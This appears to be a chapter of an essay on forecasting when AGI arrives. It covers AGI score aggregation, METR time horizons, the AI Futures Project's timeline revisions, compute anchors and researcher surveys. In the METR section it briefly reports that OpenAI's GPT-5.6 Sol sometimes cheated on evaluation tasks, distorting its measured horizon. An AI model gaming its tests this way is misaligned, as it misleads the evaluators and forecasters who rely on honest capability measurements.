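In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores, in points out of ten:

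| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models, so the latest official score is for a system from August 2025.

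The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from experience after training. Users get around this by feeding a model everything relevant at the start of each session, which works for an afternoon but becomes impractical over weeks.

### What one zero does to the total

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

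Other ways of combining the scores penalize low scores much more. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Taking the minimum has the same effect, because the result is the score in the system's worst domain. With the minimum, a system reaches 100% only when it has mastered the last domain, much as AGI in Davidson's conjunctive model arrives when the last part does.

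Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that an average lets strengths hide a total failure. He uses a family of means that runs from lenient to strict:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \cdots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

The *s* are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati's measure is the average of *M* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

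| How the scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure in the current version of the definition.)

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, which would otherwise make the mean zero. If he had used one billionth, the mean would have been 8%. His combined measure depends less on this choice. Calculated without any replacement, it would still be about 22%.

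He finds support for the 24% in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which the strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18%. This is weak evidence because a puzzle test score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so two percentages can be close by chance.

Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory storage score, which rises from 0% to 30%. That change would raise the ordinary average from 58% to 61%, which most people would call slow progress, but it would raise the true geometric mean from zero to about 55%. With a strict enough formula, a graded scale behaves almost like a yes-or-no outcome, because it stays at or near zero until the last serious gap starts to close.

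The formulas disagree less when scores are high. If the ten domains average 95%, the shortfalls total 50 percentage points, so the weakest domain scores at least 50% and the geometric mean is at least 93%. The choice of formula greatly affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI, but it matters less for deciding whether a system that averages 95% counts as AGI. Someone who judges by the minimum score could still decide that it doesn't.

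### How far along 57% is

Scores on this scale have risen much faster in recent years. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the first 27 points took 67 years and the next 30 took less than two and a half. A straight line through GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%) reaches 95% in September 2028 and 100% early in 2029. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the time to AGI has passed. If it did, AGI would arrive in about 2077.

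Extending the scores in a straight line is also unreliable, because the points don't represent equal amounts of work. GPT-5 gained ten of its 30 extra points in visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. It gained another ten in mathematics and in reading and writing, where it now has full marks and can't gain any more. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, the three domains where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. If scores in those three never improved, the total could not go above 77%.

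A better approach is to ask how hard each gap is to close. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott do this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They sort advances into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts that reshape the whole field. They think ordinary engineering will probably close most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. They think memory storage is an exception that needs a breakthrough, though probably not a shift that reshapes the field.

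Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His 2028 date is close to where the straight line reaches 95%, but his reasons are different and easier to check. Without the breakthrough in memory, the score will stay at 90% or below, however good the engineering is. A forecaster might reasonably extrapolate the other nine domains and treat the memory breakthrough as something that succeeds or fails each year.

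### Several sharp lines in place of one

Levels spare people from arguing over a single threshold, but each level has its own. In DeepMind's 2023 grid, a general system at the 49th percentile is Emerging, and one at the 51st is Competent. The phrase "most tasks" adds another threshold, which is vague. In the notation used earlier, the forecaster now has a separate date *T*(*θ*) for each level. When a system reaches Competent, the forecaster learns something about when one might reach Expert, whereas Davidson's isolated person learns only that AGI has not yet arrived, until it does. But each of these dates can still have borderline cases.

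A scale with many dimensions has many more thresholds. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) adapts the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they could use. It scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and tool use, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. There are five levels, from fixed office scripts at AAI-0 to full AGI at AAI-4, and a system enters a level by meeting numerical minimums, called gates. A gate on every axis for each of the four steps up would make forty thresholds.

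Chojecki's generality axis is the fraction of domains in which a system's average quality reaches a set threshold, so it depends on pass-or-fail results. With five domains and a threshold of 80%, a system that scores 79% in every domain has a raw generality of zero, while one that scores 81% in every domain has a raw generality of one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up, is stricter. A system has to pass the threshold in every family of tests, and its worst result in a family is its score for that family, so a single bad result can keep it one level lower.

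### Disputes over people, abilities and tests

Anyone who measures AI against people has to say which people. Aguilera Briones objects that the link between percentiles and levels in DeepMind's grid needs further specification. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by describing the sample, giving people and systems the same instructions and tools, and asking for an estimate of the uncertainty in every score. The "well-educated adult" in the Hendrycks definition is also a more demanding standard than it sounds. The group explains that 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, so many graduates would fall short of AGI by this definition.

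The choice of abilities can be disputed as well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten machine domains to the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of sixteen broad human abilities, with the six physical or sensory ones removed. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory, gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. Under that formula, a system that scored 57% on mental abilities and had no sensorimotor ability would get about 29% overall.

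Speed, another example, makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that their results depend on the ones they chose. Burnell and colleagues argue more broadly that existing efforts, including the Hendrycks score, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

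Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. Developers may also have trained a system on the questions, knowingly or not. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues define their scale by tasks and let graders use different tests. They also advise rewording the questions to catch systems that have only memorised the answers. Changing the tests and questions helps protect a single measurement from these problems, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

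### What a forecaster needs from a scale

To extrapolate a scale, a forecaster needs measurements that mean the same thing each year. If graders in 2027 use harder tests than those used in 2025, the score could stay flat while AI systems improve a great deal. The graders could also run the new tests on GPT-5, which would show how much of any change in score comes from the tests.

The software around a model has to be comparable too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the standard software that the testers use for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A trend line that mixed the two setups could show a gain of 37 points with no change in the model. Burnell and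 colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, including tools, because that is what people use, but they acknowledge that the score then depends partly on the tools. Chojecki would keep the rules for counting costs the same during each round of comparison and archive the materials so others could repeat the tests.

Equal intervals on the scale also have to represent equal improvements, and on a percentile scale they generally don't. Suppose human skill at some task follows a bell curve, and AI starts at the human median and improves by half a standard deviation a year. Its percentile in successive years is 50, 69, 84, 93, 98 and 99.4. Progress is steady, but the yearly gain shrinks from 19 points to less than two, so someone who plotted the percentiles would think AI was stalling. Converting them back into standard deviations fixes this until the system beats everyone in the sample. Its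 percentile is then 100, which can't be converted into a finite number of standard deviations. A time horizon, measured in hours of human work, has no such ceiling in principle.

Finally, someone has to state the threshold in advance, as Khoja does with his 95%. A careful forecaster would also specify who does the grading and whether any single domain may lag far behind, since a system can score 95% overall with only 50% on memory storage. DeepMind's 2026 plan sets no threshold, so the forecaster has to choose one. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion.

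## Forecasts that wait for a measured trend to cross a threshold

A forecaster who has a usable scale and a threshold can measure how far AI has come and how fast it is moving, instead of counting failures. This changes both the spread of the forecast and what the past can contribute to it.

If a trial-based forecast gives AGI a known 1-in-100 chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 100 years, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also about 100 years. AGI then has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and an 8% chance of taking more than 250. Past failures don't shorten the wait, so after 70 years without AGI, the average remaining wait is still 100 years.

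Now suppose that each year adds some progress, averaging one unit with a standard deviation of one, and that AGI needs 100 units. The average wait is again about 100 years, but good and bad years mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total after 100 years is √100, or 10 units, which at one unit a year is about 10 years. In general, if progress averages *μ* a year with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the threshold is *θ*, then

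$$\text{spread of the arrival date} \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\theta}}{\mu^{3/2}}$$

A forecaster who has observed 70 units knows that only 30 remain. The average wait is then about 30 years, with a spread of five or six.

The forecast is this narrow only because the forecaster knows both the threshold and the average rate. If the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, the spread grows from 10 years to about 31. If the rate is equally likely to be half a unit or two units a year, AGI is either about 200 years away or about 50. Seventy years of measurements without AGI would settle the past rate fairly well, though the rate could still change. The forecaster would learn much less about the threshold, only that it is above 70 units, which leaves an average wait of about 40 years, give or take 24. Ruling out the lower thresholds is still a failure update, even though nobody is counting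 trials.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took from one second to 16 hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

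$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes, not by how long the AI works. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, and it might finish in twenty minutes.

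Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

Forecasters disagree about how fast the horizon is growing. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised the set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable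 share of spending on computing. A company can increase that spending very fast only while it is a small part of the budget.

The slowdown doesn't seem to have begun by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

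### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is now *c* and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is *c* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the threshold *θ* and solving for *t* gives

$$t = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\theta}{c}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the trend reaches the threshold. From 16 hours, reaching one working month (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, and reaching one working year (2,000 hours) takes 7.0.

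| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year of work | 28 months | 49 months |
| Gap between the two | 14 months | 25 months |

The one-year threshold is twelve times as high as the one-month threshold, but switching from one to the other moves the forecast date by only one to two years. The choice of threshold matters less if steady exponential growth continues. The doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is. Adding one month to the doubling time delays the one-month threshold by about three and a half months and the one-year threshold by seven.

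The November figures give earlier dates. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of one 40-hour work week when OpenAI released it in September 2026, and horizons double every 3.6 months, they would reach the one-month threshold in April 2027 and the one-year threshold in May 2028.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. The uncertainty grew as models approached the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of 4.9 hours with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. For Opus 4.6, released three months later, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of this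 interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. For a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6, uncertainty about the present value therefore matters about as much as the choice between a threshold of a month of work and one of a year.

METR put the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It warned on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In June it had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tests. The model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Those figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the faster rate and 32 at the slower one.

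An error in the latest value distorts the forecast in two ways if the forecaster also uses that value to estimate the trend. If the newest model's true horizon is lower than it looks, AI is further from the threshold than the forecaster thinks and has also been improving more slowly.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be comparable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time humans need for a task adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

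That may not be bad news for anyone extrapolating. In Lee's list, the horizon took 21 months to go from four minutes to 40, mostly through the easy range, and then 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, through the harder one. If Fithian is right, progress has sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. His result is still a reason not to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same for tasks that take a month or a year.

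### Hours on a test and hours at work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of these forecasts, objects to the success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% level arbitrary and notes that the 80% version of the graph looks much less alarming. The size of the difference follows from METR's curve. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Taking its 50% horizon as 16 hours makes *β* equal to 1, and the curve then gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. (The curve has little data behind it at that end, so this is only a rough illustration.)

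At the faster rate, reaching 80% reliability takes two more doublings, or eight months, and reaching 99% takes 6.6 doublings, or more than two years. If the slope of the curve stays the same, all these horizons double at the same rate, so demanding more reliability has the same effect as choosing a higher threshold.

Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few punish mistakes. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. If those people were slower than typical experts by some constant factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor. Correcting the error would leave the doubling time, *D*, unchanged but make the forecast date later by *D* × log₂ of the factor.

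Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the factor is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the METR trend are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. A constant factor of 33 would mean five extra doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate.

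Naam thinks the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening, which makes it worse than a delay. In his analysis, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implied. If that continues, a fixed correction won't bring the benchmark into line with real work, and the forecaster will need a separate doubling time for each.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more encouraging figures at lower success rates. It reports that from March to October, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is in line with METR's older trend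 and possibly faster. The disagreement with Naam may therefore come partly from the choice of success rate, since systems can improve quickly at occasionally completing hard tasks while remaining unreliable on easy ones.

Success rates also depend on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work whose results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning depends on checking them. METR included some work of this kind in its November update by asking models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

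AI might therefore reach a one-month threshold on METR's tasks long before it can do a month of an ordinary job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends, using weaker data, in areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. A forecast of AGI needs a similar measurement for every kind of work in its definition, and the forecast date is when the last kind crosses the threshold.

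### The AI Futures Project's thresholds

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made some of the most influential forecasts from time horizons. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI take over its own development in 2027. One of the group's main milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is a yes-or-no event, so the group has to estimate what time horizon corresponds to it.

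In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

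The simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much each change matters. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours, it reaches three working years in 58 months with the old doubling time, and one working year in 36 months with the new one. Lowering the threshold accounts for about nine months of the 22-month difference, and the faster doubling accounts for about thirteen.

An earlier section warned against choosing a threshold after seeing the results. Kokotajlo's revision is more defensible because he kept his definition of the automated coder and revised his estimate of how long a horizon such a system would have. A new model can be evidence about that. But revising this estimate can move his forecast by most of a year without any change in the measured trend.

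The group's full model is more complicated than the formula, partly because it allows for each doubling to come faster than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for *n* doublings is

$$4 \times \frac{1-0.9^{n}}{0.1} \text{ months}$$

which never exceeds 40 months, however large *n* is. From 16 hours, the one-month threshold is then 12 months away and the one-year threshold 21 months away. The gap has shrunk from 14 months to nine, and a horizon of a thousand years would also arrive before the 40 months were up. With growth like this, the choice of threshold matters less and less, but the forecast depends heavily on the 10%, which is hard to estimate from a few noisy measurements.

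By August the group had lost some of its confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. A company might keep its engineers even if AI could do any well-defined year-long task, because much of their work is deciding what the task should be. The group turned to two other trends, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up their software engineers. It projects how far uplift exceeds one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that amount is 0.5, and after two doublings they are three times as fast. The group prefers uplift because it is closer to the event it is forecasting, though someone still has to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

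### A revision in November

The latest update came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI itself probably caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments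 deliberately slowed AI development. The group got there by projecting several different trends:

| What the group projected | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and designing research | July or September 2027 |
| AI's share of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up to research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
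| The full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

For the last row, the group ran its model many times with different inputs and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. Such a measurement can move the forecast in either direction, unlike a failed trial in Davidson's main model.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. A result that surprising may be a reason to discard the model instead of keeping the few histories that fit. The group recognises this and discusses several ways its model could be wrong. It also found that the forecast gets later if the histories must match a smaller speed-up in May as well.

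Most of the methods depend on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the cause of the acceleration from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found strongest. METR ruled out increased computing power as the explanation, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration. If they are right, the trend could slow when spending slows.

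The group has moved its dates in both directions. At the end of 2025 it had pushed them back by about three years, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Eleven months later, the group again expected the decisive step in 2027. A forecast based on measurements should change with news about AI, but it also changes with measurement error and new opinions about where the threshold lies.

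Thresholds can be useful even to people who don't trust the dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest using them as signals to revisit a plan. They think anyone assuming that AGI is far off should reconsider if, for example, AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI has automated more than half of AI research. A government can act on that advice without deciding whether AGI requires a horizon of one year or three.

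### Thresholds in computing power

Before time horizons existed, the most influential forecasts of this type used computing power. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of the time. She took her estimates from biology, so people call them biological anchors. They ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, what all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Estimates based on neural networks of about the brain's capacity fell between these. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the budgets of AI developers to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median was about 2050, and two years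 later she moved it to about 2040.

The arithmetic is the same as for time horizons, but the thresholds are much further apart. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, as in Davidson's rough calculation, it takes 34 years to cross the 17 factors of ten between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors, compared with 14 to 25 months between the one-month and one-year horizons. Even a forecaster who knows the trend in computing power very accurately can therefore have a wide forecast, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the threshold.

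These two kinds of threshold also need different evidence. Computing power is an input to AI development, while a time horizon measures the result. A training run of 10³⁶ operations might produce AGI, or it might fall short. If it falls short, the forecaster learns that the requirement was higher than 10³⁶ or that the developers made poor use of their computers.

### Failures that raise the estimate

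In one version of his 2021 model, Davidson assumes that the computing power AGI requires has an upper limit and is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten below it. This is a log-uniform distribution, so called because the logarithm of the requirement is equally likely to take any value in the range. If the logarithm (to base 10) has an upper limit of *b*, and developers have reached *x* without producing AGI, the chance that the next factor of ten produces it is

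$$P(\text{success in the next factor of ten}) = \frac{1}{b-x}$$

If the range runs from Cotra's lowest anchor to her highest, 17 factors of ten remain at 10²⁴ operations, and the first has a 1/17 chance, or 6%, of producing AGI. If developers reach 10³¹ without success, the chance for the next factor rises to 10%. If they continue to fail, it reaches 20% at 10³⁶ and 100% at 10⁴⁰.

The same failures would lower the estimate in Davidson's main model, because it has no upper limit. When there is a limit, as in the earlier example of a job that takes at most four years, each failure rules out a possibility and makes the remaining ones more likely.

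The estimate can rise even if the limit is doubtful. Suppose someone has lost a key and is 80% sure that it is in one of a desk's ten drawers, each equally likely. The first drawer has an 8% chance of holding the key. If the first nine are empty, the tenth has a 29% chance, but the probability that the key is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 29%. Likewise, when increases in computing power fail to produce AGI, someone who expects it below a certain limit can think the next increase is more likely to succeed while growing less sure that the limit is right.

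The forecast depends on where the limit is. If developers have reached 10²⁶ operations without AGI and multiply that by ten every two years, they will add five factors of ten in the next ten years. With a limit of 10⁴¹, the chance of AGI in that time is 5/15, or 33%. With a limit of 10³⁶ it is 50%, and with a limit of 10³¹ it is 100%.

Evolution can serve as an upper limit because it produced human intelligence, so repeating its computation ought to be enough. But evolution also depended on a whole planet, and an estimate that counts only nervous systems leaves out the computation needed to simulate that planet. Intelligence may also be a rare outcome of evolution, in which case most repetitions would fail. We can't rule this out from our own existence, because however rare intelligence is, observers would find themselves on a planet where it evolved.

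Like Davidson's main model, the log-uniform model ignores what AI can do. After a failure, it raises the estimate by the same amount whether the best system has improved a lot or hardly at all.

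## Surveys and forecasting questions that need a yes-or-no answer

Many of the dates people quote for AGI come from asking researchers or forecasters, not from a model. The question has to describe an event that either will or won't have happened by a given year, and its wording can move the answer by decades.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in technology, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to its methods *FAQ*, the group kept the invitation vague about the survey's topic and paid people to take part, so that it wouldn't hear mainly from those with strong opinions.

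*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey that randomly assigned respondents one of two descriptions in place of "AGI". Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms adopt.

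The combined forecast gave an even chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, so changing the wording moved the date by 69 years. The all-tasks date moved by only 13 years between the 2022 survey and this one, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The dates are also in the wrong order. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large and complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year *t*, it follows that

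$$P(\text{all occupations by } t) \ \ge\ P(\text{all tasks by } t)$$

and the median date for occupations can't be the later one. Grace originally meant "task" this broadly, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during two of the surveys.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any averaging or curve-fitting. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

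| Median answer | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in both formats, but the format also affects the forecasts. In Grace and colleagues' analysis, people who named years put an even chance of automating all tasks 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away, using the same definition.

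The 2116 estimate is less reliable than it looks. Respondents who gave probabilities for occupations answered only for the next 50 years, so their forecasts after 2073 come from a fitted curve, which assumes that full automation happens eventually. Adamczewski also found that opinion about occupations was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of people gave a probability near zero and another gave one near 100%, so an average of 50% reflects the views of few respondents.

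### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only the all-tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. But for this to explain most of a 69-year difference, respondents would have to expect a catastrophe that sets AI back by decades, and to have noticed that the other question didn't rule it out. The LessWrong author doubts that most people read so closely.

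Perhaps respondents thought about adoption when they saw the word "labor", despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in a published report when they describe the all-occupations forecast as one that requires economic deployment, so someone filling in a survey could easily make it too. Taken literally, though, this explanation means respondents expect firms to go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

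Some respondents may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical work. Others may have pictured a task as narrow and well specified, such as translating a page, and an occupation as also including vague responsibilities, such as keeping a client happy. The LessWrong author's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a task to be.

The preceding questions probably contributed. Respondents in the occupations group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. The other group had seen four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for automating all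 of them.

The LessWrong post suggests checking whether people who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for "all tasks". If they did, the examples were shaping what the phrase meant to them. Another test is to ask the same people both questions. So far the contradiction is between two groups, and perhaps few individuals would contradict themselves if they saw both questions.

Grace and colleagues also asked about degree, having respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that covered 40% in ten years would need fifteen more to cover the other 60% at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. But this projection is for a typical area, and the date for automating everything depends on the slowest area.

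### The surveys since 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) first reported the gap, based on answers from 352 researchers, and it has reappeared each time the survey has been repeated.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

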